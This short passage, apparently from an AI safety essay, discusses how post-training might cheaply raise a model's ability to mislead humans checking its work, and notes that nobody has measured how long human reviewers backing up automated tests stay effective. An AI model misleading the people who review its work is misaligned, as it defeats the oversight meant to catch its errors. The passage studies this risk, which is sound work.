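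Current evidence isn't enough to tell which of these cases is most likely. Programming has received more investment, but in persuasion a prompt or reward model that takes little compute can replace a large amount of scaling. Nobody has measured how much post-training enhancements improve a model's ability to mislead someone checking its work. A developer that relies on human reviewers as a backup for automated tests would need that measurement to know how long the reviewers will remain effective.
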